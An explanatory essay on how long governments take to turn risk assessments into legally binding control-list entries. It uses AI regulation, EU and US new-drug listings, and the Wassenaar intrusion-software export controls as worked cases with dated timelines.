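# From risk assessment to legal control: how long it takes to list dangerous AI capabilities and systems

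## How a risk assessment becomes a legal control, and how to measure the delay

Governments control many dangerous goods and activities through control lists, which are set out in laws or regulations. An entry might name a drug, a chemical, a machine part or a type of software. From a set day, anyone who makes, sells, exports or uses the listed item must stop, obtain a licence or meet some special duty. Listing is the legal act of adding an entry. It usually follows a risk assessment, in which a competent body documents its judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is. Months or years can pass between the assessment and the listing. This delay matters a good deal for artificial intelligence (AI), because the systems in question may have changed by the time the entry takes effect.

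In 2025 the British government introduced a bill that included a new offence of making, possessing or supplying software for generating child sexual abuse images. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, when it received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. The offence is in section 72 and carries up to five years in prison. Under section 255, most of the Act's provisions take effect only on a day that a minister appoints by regulations. The law firm DWF reported in its briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the first such regulations started only certain provisions, on 29 June. On 25 August, almost four months after Royal Assent, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force and prosecutors could not charge anyone with the offence.

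### What an entry does

The simplest entry is a ban. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the EU's AI Act has forbidden anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their consent. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

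Other entries leave the activity legal but require a licence. Export controls mostly work this way. A US company that wants to export a listed chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that keeps the export control list for dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). BIS reviews the item, the destination and the buyer, then grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.

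An entry can also attach duties to a product that stays on sale. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) compares two levels of these duties in the AI Act. Providers of tools for screening CVs, medical diagnosis or border control must meet strict requirements, while a chatbot's provider only has to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

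Whoever drafts an entry also needs to draft its exemptions. Section 72 has a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime, and others for the security services and for OFCOM, the British communications regulator. Internet providers that only carry the data commit no offence. Without such exemptions, a ban can stop the testing that the next risk assessment depends on, because people who test a dangerous tool have to possess it.

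### Six dates

Six events mark the path from a risk to a working control.

| Date | What fixes it |
|---|---|
| First public warning | A researcher, company, official or journalist describes the harm in public |
| Formal risk assessment | A competent body puts its judgement of likelihood and severity on record |
| Proposed entry | A government, agency or legislator publishes wording for the entry |
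| Adoption | The body with the power to do so approves the final wording |
| Day the control binds | Breaking the rule becomes unlawful |
| First enforcement | An authority charges, fines or stops someone under the entry |

The listing delay runs from the formal risk assessment to the day the control becomes legally binding. A public warning is a poor starting point because people warn of many things that never turn out to need a law, and in hindsight one can nearly always find an earlier warning. Section 72 illustrates why adoption is a poor end point.

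The measured delay depends on the starting date, as another British law shows. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created new offences concerning intimate images. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, the House of Lords agreed to an amendment on 5 February 2025, the Act was adopted on 11 June 2025, and the offences entered into force on 6 February 2026. The delay is therefore about a year if counted from the amendment, but almost eight months if counted from adoption.

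| Count starts at | Days until the offences bound |
|---|---|
| Amendment, 5 February 2025 | 366 |
| Adoption, 11 June 2025 | 240 |

A writer could honestly report the delay for the same offences as twelve months or eight, depending on the start date. Neither figure is a listing delay in the strict sense, because neither starts from a risk assessment. If a competent body had assessed the harm in February 2024, the delay would be twenty-four months instead of twelve. Parliament took 126 of the 366 days to settle the wording, and the other 240, about two thirds, passed after that.

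Real cases do not always follow the sequence in the table. A US agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. The agency then publishes the proposed entry and adopts it in one step. A government in a hurry may impose a control first and document its reasons afterwards. Sometimes no formal assessment exists, so the delay has to be measured from another date, which the writer must name.

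Some risks have been assessed but not listed. For these, the time since the assessment is only a lower bound on the delay. If a competent body assessed a risk ten months ago, its listing delay is at least ten months, and it may never be listed. Leaving such cases out would bias any comparison, because the sample would contain only listed risks.

Enforcement needs its own date because a binding rule can have little visible effect at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU after the December ban took effect. The article appeared only one day after the ban began, so it isn't evidence that enforcement has failed. But readers can learn little from the binding date alone about whether the harm has stopped.

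### Where entries come from

In the United States, Congress gives an agency the power to regulate. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and then publishes a final rule with a starting date. It can also issue an interim final rule without waiting for comments, though it may amend the rule later in response to them.

An EU law can empower the European Commission to change certain parts of it, often a list in an annex, through a delegated act instead of a new legislative procedure. The act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within a set period.

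International bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agree on common control-list entries by consensus. An exporter has to comply with an entry only after its own government has written it into national law, and each government does so on its own timetable.

### Four kinds of entry

Every entry has to describe what it controls, and the description largely decides how well the entry ages.

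A **named item** is one particular thing, such as a single molecule or an AI model listed under its product name. Everyone can tell what the entry covers, but the maker can avoid it by slightly changing the product.

A **class definition** covers everything that shares certain features, such as every molecule with the same chemical core or all software made for breaking into other people's devices. It applies even to things that did not exist when the drafters wrote it. To write one, drafters have to know which features make something dangerous, and if they define the class too broadly, it also covers harmless things.

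A **threshold** is a measurable value above which an entry applies. In AI, the value is usually a chip's performance or the amount of computation used to train a model.

A current AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run examples through the model, compare its output with the desired output and adjust the weights slightly. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge, and can send the copy abroad over an ordinary internet connection. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Controlling weights is therefore more like controlling information than controlling goods.

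Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The figures are so large that people write them as powers of ten; 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ would not apply to it. With 20 trillion tokens the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the rule applies.

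A developer can work out whether its model will exceed such a threshold before training starts, and the authority need not wait for harm before acting. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. A better training method can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and a company can aim to finish just below the threshold. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats such reactions, including circumvention, as one of four features that set the regulation of new technologies apart, along with scarce early information, continual change and the possibility of extreme outcomes.

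Regulators can also calculate how long a threshold will stay ahead of the market. If they set it at k times the highest value on the market, and that highest value doubles every d months, products reach the threshold after d × log₂ k months. With a threshold ten times the highest value and a doubling every six months, that takes about 20 months. If the listing delay is also 20 months, products will have reached the threshold by the time the control takes effect.

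Legislators made a related mistake with ozone. In 1990 the US Congress gave states with polluted air a rising scale of duties based on the existing ozone standard, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The Environmental Protection Agency had to review that standard every five years by law, and in 1997 it changed both the level and how it was measured. The scale in the statute no longer fit the new standard, and years of litigation and repair followed.

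Finally, an entry can depend on a **use or user**, meaning what someone does with an item or who receives it. The high-risk part of the AI Act is based on use, and export authorities keep lists of foreign companies to which nobody may sell certain goods without a licence. This approach suits products whose danger varies with the setting. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that someone repurposes for mental health advice. The software is the same, but the risk is much higher. However, an authority cannot tell the purpose from the product alone, so it has to find out what the buyer is doing.

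Many entries mix these kinds. Section 72, for example, covers any "thing" made or adapted for creating the illegal images, which is a class defined by its use. "Thing" includes programs, services and information in electronic form, which on its face is wide enough to cover a file of model weights.

### Too late, or the wrong thing

Some delay can be useful, because a government can err by controlling the wrong thing as well as by acting too late. A late control may arrive after people have suffered the harm or after copies have spread beyond reach. But a poorly chosen entry can burden harmless activity, miss the dangerous kind, or do both. *Adaptive Regulation* makes this point by describing regulation as a technology that, like any other, has benefits and harmful side effects.

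Wrong entries can last for decades. In 1958 the US Congress banned every food additive that tests had found to cause cancer in animals. Legislators believed such substances were rare, but researchers soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after the ban.

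In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic account of why both errors, listing the wrong thing and listing too late, are hard to avoid. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his central argument, that while a technology is young enough to control, too little is known of its social harms to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The early lack of knowledge leads to wrong entries, and the later difficulty of control leads to late ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives the usual reason for the later difficulty, which is that people and firms with an interest in the technology have by then gathered around it and resist control.

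Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a different obstacle, which he calls the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he defined it as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In ASU News' *Exploring the intersection of law and technology* (2024), he put it more absolutely: "technology will always move faster than any legal text". He argues that the problem arises because legislators write rules as if the technology would stand still, and because the institutions that could update those rules have become slower.

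*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), published on the commentary site Technology Liberation Front, treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The difference matters for the design of control lists, because a faster procedure solves the problem if slow procedure is the only cause, but merely produces the wrong entry sooner if regulators don't know enough about the technology. Italy's response to ChatGPT, which Currie and colleagues cite as a case of the pacing problem, has elements of both problems. The country's privacy regulator temporarily banned the chatbot within months of its release in late 2022. It could act that quickly because it already had a privacy law to apply, but for the same reason the ban concerned personal data and not what the model could do.

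Neither obstacle is as absolute as it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success, even where regulation started late. Governments began to control car emissions only after millions of polluting cars were on the road, for example, but the controls caught up. The article explains such successes by separating knowledge from control. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but were confined to a limited number of facilities or standard designs, run by technically competent operators. They did worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and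 weakly defined technological capabilities".

By that test, governments are likely to list advanced AI chips sooner, and with fewer mistakes, than they list AI capabilities. An advanced chip is a physical object with measurable performance, and few companies can make one. The capabilities of a general-purpose model are much harder to define, and anyone with the hardware can run the model if its weights are published.

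Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted decisions to stay easy to correct. On their reading, knowledge from a class of similar decisions can prevent a large mistake, even if that knowledge is not about the new technology itself. Drug authorities, for example, have for years been deciding whether to ban substances that chemists had only just invented.

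## New synthetic drugs: a listing procedure with legal deadlines

Drug laws have traditionally named the molecules they ban. A chemist who knows which part of a banned molecule produces its effect can change an atom or a small group elsewhere and often make a drug that feels much the same. Until somebody adds the new molecule to the list, sellers can offer it openly as a legal substitute. This lag is the closest older parallel to the pacing problem in AI.

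European countries reported more than 1,000 new substances to the EU's early warning system between 1997 and the end of 2025, according to *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026) by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA). EUDA counted 66 in 2016 alone, more than one a week. The agency was called the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA) until 2024.

The EU responded by writing deadlines into its listing procedure in 2005, and it shortened most of them in 2017. Its legal acts record when the scientists reported and when member states had to update their laws, so anyone can work out the listing delay to the day.

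### From early warning to national law

The procedure usually starts when a police or customs laboratory finds a substance it does not recognise. The country's drug monitoring office and its Europol unit send the details to the EU drugs agency, which collects these reports from all member states. If the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states is worried about the substance, the agency writes an initial report. For this report, the agency asks the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contains the substance and asks Europol about the involvement of criminal groups. It must finish the report within five weeks of making those requests.

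The Commission then has two weeks to order a risk assessment, and the agency's Scientific Committee has six weeks to complete it. The committee looks at toxicity, dependence, social harm, how far the substance has spread, and whether industry or researchers use it. It does not assess active ingredients of authorised medicines. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union set these rules in *Regulation (EU) 2017/2101* (2017), which a newer regulation replaced in July 2024.

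Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (2017), the Commission adds the substance to the EU list by a delegated act. It must consider whether the substance is spreading significantly and whether it threatens life. Parliament and Council have two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. If neither objects, the act appears in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force twenty days later. Member states then have six months to change their own criminal law. Police charge people under national law, so the control binds sellers only after their country has made this change.

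The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2005) had set up a similar sequence with longer time limits.

| Step | 2005 rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| First report on the substance | 6 weeks for national data, then 4 for writing | 5 weeks from the agency's requests for data |
| Order for a risk assessment | 4 weeks for governments to declare support; no limit for the Council's vote | 2 weeks |
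| Risk assessment | 12 weeks | 6 weeks, extendable |
| Proposal or act to list | 6 weeks | "Without undue delay" |
| Approval | Council vote, no limit | 2 months to object, extendable to 4 |
| National law | 12 months | 6 months |

In the preamble to the 2005 Decision, the Council promised deadlines in "every phase of the procedure", but it set none for its own votes. The 2017 reform closed that gap but removed the Commission's six-week deadline for proposing a listing. The six weeks now apply only if the Commission decides against listing and has to explain why.

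### Mephedrone

Mephedrone is a synthetic cathinone, a stimulant related to the active substance in the khat plant. It had been on sale in Europe since about 2007, mostly over the internet. The British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs reported on it at the end of March 2010, and a ban took effect in mid-April, so the British listing delay was about two weeks.

The EU took much longer. The EMCDDA and Europol began a joint report in January 2010 and, according to EMCDDA's *Council calls on EU scientific experts to assess risks of mephedrone*, submitted it in late March. About two months later, on 26 May, the Council asked for a risk assessment. EMCDDA and Europol's *EMCDDA–Europol 2010 Annual Report on the implementation of Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* dates the assessment to 15 July. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on submitting 4-methylmethcathinone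 (mephedrone) to control measures* (2010) followed on 20 October. Even if the scientists had taken their full twelve weeks and reported in mid-August, the Commission would have missed its six-week deadline by about three weeks.

The Council of the European Union adopted the listing on 2 December 2010 in *Decision 2010/759* (2010), and member states had a year from that day to apply it. The national deadline fell 505 days after the assessment. Britain needed only a ministerial order and a vote in one parliament, and its advisers had already done the scientific work. The EU had to pass the file between several institutions and then wait for each country to legislate.

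The European Commission's *Assessment of the functioning of Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2011) acknowledged that new substances were appearing fast enough to challenge the established procedures, which were reformed only six years later.

### Delays since the reform

The Commission first used its new power in December 2018, but only to copy over five substances that the Council had already listed, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) explains. It has since adopted four directives that added new substances:

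- the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2020/1687* (2020), on the opioid isotonitazene
- the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2021/802* (2021), on MDMB-4en-PINACA and 4F-MDMB-BICA, two drugs that imitate cannabis
- the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/1326* (2022), on the cathinones 3-MMC and 3-CMC
- the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025), on the cathinones 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC

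Isotonitazene shows how the institutions use their time limits. The agency issued its initial report on 3 April 2020. The Commission ordered the risk assessment on 17 April, at the end of its two-week limit, and the agency delivered it on 29 May, at the end of its six-week limit. The Commission then took 96 days to adopt the act, a step with no fixed limit.

| Listing | Days from assessment to adoption | Adoption to publication | Publication to national deadline | Total |
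|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone (2005 rules) | 140 | 6 | 359 | 505 |
| Isotonitazene | 96 | 72 | 202 | 370 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA, 4F-MDMB-BICA | 93 | 69 | 203 | 365 |
| 3-MMC, 3-CMC | 113 | 133 | 204 | 450 |
| 2-MMC, NEP, 4-BMC | 140 | 70 | 201 | 411 |

The four later listings took 399 days on average, about a fifth less than mephedrone, but the whole reduction comes from the shorter national deadline. At EU level, mephedrone took 146 days from assessment to publication, while the later listings took between 162 and 246. Mephedrone is a single case that had already alarmed several governments, so the Council may have dealt with it faster than usual. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that the reform sped up the EU's own work after the assessment. It did speed up the steps before the assessment, replacing the two months the Council took to order one for mephedrone with two weeks.

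3-MMC and 3-CMC took the longest, partly because Parliament asked for two more months to examine the act. Parliament then raised no objection, according to Parltrack's *Inclusion of new psychoactive substances in the definition of 'drug'* (2022).

These totals run to the legal deadline for countries to change their own rules, but many countries had acted long before. By the time the EU listed 3-MMC, 22 of its 27 member states already controlled it in some form. Only five already controlled isotonitazene, so the directive listing it changed the law in far more countries. A country that missed its deadline would have a longer delay than the table shows.

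The length of the delay also depends on which assessment is counted as the first. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 3-MMC in November 2016 and could not agree on a recommendation. The delay was more than six years if counted from that review.

A much shorter procedure would still have come too late for some victims. 4F-MDMB-BICA had appeared on the EU market by March 2020, and one country reported 21 deaths associated with it between May and August. The agency submitted its risk assessment in December.

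### What sellers did next

Mephedrone's full name is 4-methylmethcathinone, or 4-MMC. The number gives the position of a methyl group, a small side group, on the molecule's ring. There are only three distinct positions: 2, 3 and 4. The EU adopted its listing of 4-MMC in 2010, 3-MMC in 2022 and 2-MMC in 2025. The three listings took almost fifteen years, although a drafter could have covered all three versions of the molecule in a single line.

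The substitutes reached the EU market early, 3-MMC by 2012 and 2-MMC by 2013, but trade in 2-MMC grew sharply only around the time 3-MMC became illegal across the EU. Of the 2,196 cases that member states reported between 2013 and 2024, 1,902 date from 2022 or later, and these involved 45.7 tonnes. The European Commission says that sellers market 2-MMC at least partly as a "legal" replacement for controlled stimulants.

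This timing is consistent with substitution but does not prove it, because the whole cathinone market was growing. EUDA puts the reported quantity of synthetic cathinones at 4.5 tonnes in 2021, 27 in 2022 and 37 in 2023. Most of it came in a small number of bulk shipments from India, and a few large seizures can change such figures considerably. Still, listing 3-MMC and 3-CMC clearly did not shrink the overall trade in synthetic cathinones.

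The market also kept growing after the ban on mephedrone. EMCDDA and Europol counted 170 online shops selling new substances in January 2010 and 314 a year later. Countries reported 41 new substances in 2010, 49 in 2011 and 73 in 2012. Better detection probably explains part of the rise, and nobody knows how many new substances would have appeared without the ban.

By January 2026 the EU list contained 32 substances, while the early warning system contained more than 1,000. These figures slightly overstate the gap, because EU law also covers drugs that the United Nations has listed, and many new substances never find a market. But an authority that needs a separate scientific report for each molecule or small group of molecules can deal with only a small share of new substances.

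### Temporary listing

One remedy is to impose the control first and finish the assessment afterwards. Britain introduced temporary class drug orders in 2011, after its experience with mephedrone. These orders let the Home Secretary ban the supply and import of a substance for up to a year if people are misusing it or are likely to, and if it could cause harm. Possession for personal use remains legal during that time. The Advisory Council uses the year to decide whether to recommend a permanent ban.

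The first such order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a substitute for the anaesthetic ketamine. Britain made the ban permanent early the next year. The EU adopted its listing in October 2015, three and a half years after the first British order.

In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can, with 30 days' notice, temporarily place a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The temporary listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year while it works on a permanent one. The agency first considers how people abuse the drug and its risk to public health, and leaves the fuller scientific and medical evaluation for later.

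A temporary listing lets a control take effect sooner, but the authority still has to finish the remaining work before the listing expires. If the listing is a mistake, it burdens lawful users in the meantime. The expiry date limits that burden only if the authority lets a poorly justified listing expire.

### Class definitions and fentanyl

A class definition covers substitutes in advance. Britain's 2010 order on mephedrone used one that covered molecules with the basic cathinone structure and certain changes to the ring, the carbon chain or the nitrogen atom. All five cathinones that the EU listed in 2022 and 2025 fit that description, so they had been illegal in Britain since April 2010. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, whose double ring put it outside the definition, and the government had to ban it separately that July. The drafters also had to exempt bupropion, an antidepressant, because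 it has the same basic structure.

The largest experiment with a class entry concerns fentanyl, an opioid that is lethal in tiny doses. Chemists can vary its molecule in many places, and the DEA had been listing the variants one at a time. In February 2018 it issued a temporary order for all "fentanyl-related substances". The order covered any unlisted molecule that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, such as a substitution on one of its rings.

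The order was due to lapse in February 2020. Congress extended it by statute several times, often for only a few months. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the class entry permanent in July 2025, after the emergency measure had been in force for almost seven and a half years. The control had taken effect quickly, but Congress took far longer than the temporary procedure allowed to decide whether to keep it.

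After the broader entry, police found far fewer of the newly covered variants, according to a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It is hard to credit the US order alone for the drop, because China, where many of the chemicals came from, controlled the whole class in 2019. American deaths involving synthetic opioids still more than doubled between 2018 and 2022. Most involved fentanyl itself, which had been controlled for decades, so the class entry removed little of the supply causing these deaths.

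Some chemists seem to have moved to another family of opioids. Isotonitazene is a strong opioid without fentanyl's chemical skeleton. It was on the European market by April 2019, and by mid-2020 the United States had reported 18 deaths involving it. Four other members of its family had appeared in Europe by then. This evidence suggests that a class definition can stop substitution within the class, but that sellers then look outside it or go back to the original drug.

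Many scientists objected to the fentanyl entry because it defines drugs by chemical structure, which predicts their effects only roughly. A small change in structure can remove a drug's effect or reverse it. Naloxone, the standard antidote to an opioid overdose, differs from the powerful opioid oxymorphone by one small group on the nitrogen atom. A class definition may therefore cover harmless compounds and possible medicines. Researchers also need special registration and secure storage to study a Schedule I substance, which discourages the research that could distinguish harmless compounds from deadly ones. The HALT Fentanyl Act addressed part of this objection by simplifying registration for researchers, but it left the class definition intact.

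Listing one molecule at a time does not fully avoid the problem either. When the EU listed 4-BMC in 2025, member states had reported no deaths or confirmed poisonings from it. The European Commission relied largely on the drug's similarity to other cathinones and acknowledged that the comparison needed further study. This is still reasoning from a class of drugs, but it takes longer because each molecule is listed separately.

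### Where the parallel with software holds

The parallel between drugs and AI is strongest for entries that list items by name, since a developer can slightly alter a model and rename it, much as a chemist can move a methyl group to avoid a listing. Assessors of a new model also have little direct evidence of harm and must reason from similar earlier models. Temporary and class entries would raise the same difficulties for AI as for drugs, though drafters would have less science to rely on.

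A listed drug such as 3-MMC remains the same molecule with the same effects on the body, and a laboratory can identify it in any powder. An AI model's abilities depend on its weights and on the tools, instructions and further training that people add. No test can determine those abilities from the weights in the way that a laboratory determines a chemical structure. Chemists also have a rough theory of which structures produce which effects, and this allowed the DEA to describe fentanyl's chemical relatives in advance. Without a comparable theory for AI, the drafters of a class definition would have to rely on measured performance or training compute.

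A leading AI model can also be overtaken by a successor within months, whereas 4-BMC had been available in the EU since at least 2011 and re-emerged in 2024. The thirteen-month delay in listing 4-BMC was therefore short compared with its time on the market.

Authorities have more places to intervene with drugs than with model weights because drugs are physical goods. Those 45.7 tonnes of 2-MMC, for example, had to be made and moved across borders. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) adds controls on nine chemicals that illegal laboratories use as ingredients, eight of them for cathinones such as mephedrone and 3-MMC. The nearest equivalent to these chemicals in AI is advanced chips.

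Drug authorities also risk less from a mistaken listing than AI authorities would. The Commission found no medical use for the three cathinones it listed in 2025, and no other use except in research and as laboratory reference samples. A general-purpose AI model may already have millions of lawful users when an authority proposes to list it, and many of them would oppose the listing.

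## Intrusion software: an entry agreed in 2013 that bound US exporters in 2022

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control exports of the systems that governments buy to break into phones and computers. EU exporters had to comply from the end of 2014, and US exporters from 7 March 2022, eight years and three months after the agreement. During part of that time, governments corrected a definition that would have hampered the people who find and fix security flaws. For almost four years after that, the US government took no public step towards imposing the control. The members published no formal risk assessment with the entry, so the delay can only be measured from their agreement.

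### Consensus first, then national law

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no deadlines like those in EU drug law. Its members drew up their first lists in 1996 and have revised them every year since. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, working groups settle the technical questions and a plenary meeting, usually in December, approves the changes. Every decision needs consensus among the members (42, according to the WTO). A single government can therefore block a new entry or the correction of an old one, and a correction that fails one December usually has to wait until the next.

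The members have promised to write agreed entries into national law, but the promise is only political, and the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves implementation to "national discretion". They are supposed to act as soon as possible, but they face no deadline and no penalty for delay.

### The entry of 2013

Reports of spyware sales to repressive governments led to the entry. In 2011, protesters who entered the offices of Egypt's state security service found a sales offer for FinFisher, a surveillance product from the European company Gamma. The next year, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab identified the same product in emails sent to Bahraini activists. According to the legal commentary site Just Security, privacy advocates supported the new controls to keep such tools from repressive governments and economic spies.

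The text works in two steps, as Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, pointed out. It first defines intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Debuggers, copy protection and tools for tracking lost devices are exempt. It then controls three things related to such software:

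- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- software for developing or producing those systems
- technology, meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software

A separate entry, which caused much less dispute, covers systems that intercept and analyse internet traffic across a network.

The list does not include intrusion software itself. This software ends up on the target's device, so if it were controlled, anyone who carried an infected phone across a border or sent a sample to a foreign antivirus company could have counted as an exporter. Experts who had taken part in the negotiations told Just Security that they meant to curb trade in commercial surveillance systems, not in the malicious code that researchers study. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* also describes the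 entry as aimed at the toolkits that companies sell.

But the third item undid much of this care. Someone who explains in detail how a program exploits a flaw may be passing on know-how for developing intrusion software, whether the recipient is a spyware firm or the company that has to fix the flaw.

### The US proposal and the researchers' objection

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule. This time it was unsure how the changes would affect business, so on 20 May 2015 it published a proposal and asked for comments, although the law did not require it to. The proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with few exceptions other than for exports to or for the US government. BIS also planned to generally refuse licences for items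 that could exploit flaws in a product that its maker did not yet know about.

The proposal stated that the entry would cover some penetration testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. It also said that controlled technology included "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities.

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. She writes a small program to prove the flaw exists and an explanation to send to the manufacturer with it. On the BIS reading, that explanation could count as controlled technology, and she would need a licence before sending it. The phone's users would stay exposed while she waited. A company under attack in several countries would face the same problem in sending its analysis to a response team abroad. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside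 the United States as an export, so a conversation with a foreign colleague might require a licence.

Researchers could not avoid the problem by leaving out the demonstration. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget (*Weaponizing code*, 2015) that he could not claim a vulnerability exists without a working program, just as a physicist could not claim a phenomenon without an experiment.

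BIS received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) wrote that complying with export controls shouldn't be so complex and confusing, even for a company with a team of lawyers. It argued that only the Wassenaar members could fix the entry's scope and urged them to do so that December. In his comment, Bratus (2015) called the language overbroad and vague, and said the guidance BIS had since issued solved neither problem.

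Later that year, Bratus (2015) made a more basic criticism in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. Drafters of export controls like to describe what a product can do, because they then need not judge anyone's intentions. Bratus argued that this fails for software, where the same functions serve attack and defence. The objection is strong, and it would apply equally to a definition of AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks. But it does not rule out every control, since an entry can also depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to do.

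### The case for control

Human rights groups had good reasons to want a licence requirement. People harmed by spyware often live under the government that bought it, so they can hardly turn to its police or courts. The seller's government may be the only authority that can stop the sale. A licence requirement makes an official examine the buyer before the sale and creates a record that a parliament or court can later inspect. Without the requirement, a company can legally sell to any government that is not under sanctions, and the public may learn of the sale only after somebody finds the spyware on a dissident's phone.

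Spyware firms are also easier to control than most software makers. They are identifiable businesses that sell to a few government customers and usually provide training and updates for years afterwards. An authority that withdraws a licence can cut off that support, which it could not do with a program that anyone can download.

The US Commerce Department eventually gave much the same reason for its own rule. It wanted to "help ensure that U.S. companies are not fueling authoritarian practices", according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021).

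The two camps agreed on more than their public quarrel suggested. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), expanding the earlier critique, accepted the aim of protecting activists and dissidents and proposed different wording to achieve it. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* argued that responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities should never fall under export controls. Officials who had helped draft the entry assured the group that they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools, but it still worried about the technology item.

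The underlying disagreement was over whether such assurances were enough. A government that wants to act quickly can adopt imperfect wording and tell researchers that they are not the target. But a negotiator's assurance does not bind a prosecutor in another country, or even the negotiator's successor. BIS confirmed the researchers' fear when it applied the wording literally and included vulnerability research in its proposal.

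### Did the 2017 exemptions work?

The United States renegotiated the entry with the other members in 2016 and 2017, and they published a revised version in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main changes. The first changed the broad wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes an attacker's tools more closely. The second added a note exempting ordinary software updates. The third, the most important for researchers, excluded "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology item.

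Both terms have narrow definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, for the purpose of resolving it. Incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Applied to common activities under the US rules, the revised text gives these results:

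| Activity | Position after the revision |
|---|---|
| Explaining a flaw to the product's maker so that it can repair it | Exempt |
| Sending an analysis of an attack to the team repairing the damage | Exempt if the information is necessary |
| Publishing research for anyone to read | Outside US export rules |
| Comparing methods privately with a researcher abroad when no repair is under way | Not clearly exempt |
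| Selling a penetration testing product abroad | May be controlled, because the disclosure exemption covers technology and not software |

The researcher with the Korean phone could therefore send her report without a licence. Researchers gained much less if they were studying a type of weakness together and did not yet have a particular product to repair.

BIS reduced the remaining burden with a national licence exception, which permits exports to most destinations without an application. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or government buyers in a long list of others, apart from narrow exemptions. Exports to private buyers in a smaller group of countries also need a licence unless the buyer is, for instance, a bank, insurer or hospital. An exporter also cannot use the exception if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without the owner's permission.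 The control defines the software by its function, and the exception added conditions about who will use it and how. BIS expected about 170 new licence applications a year.

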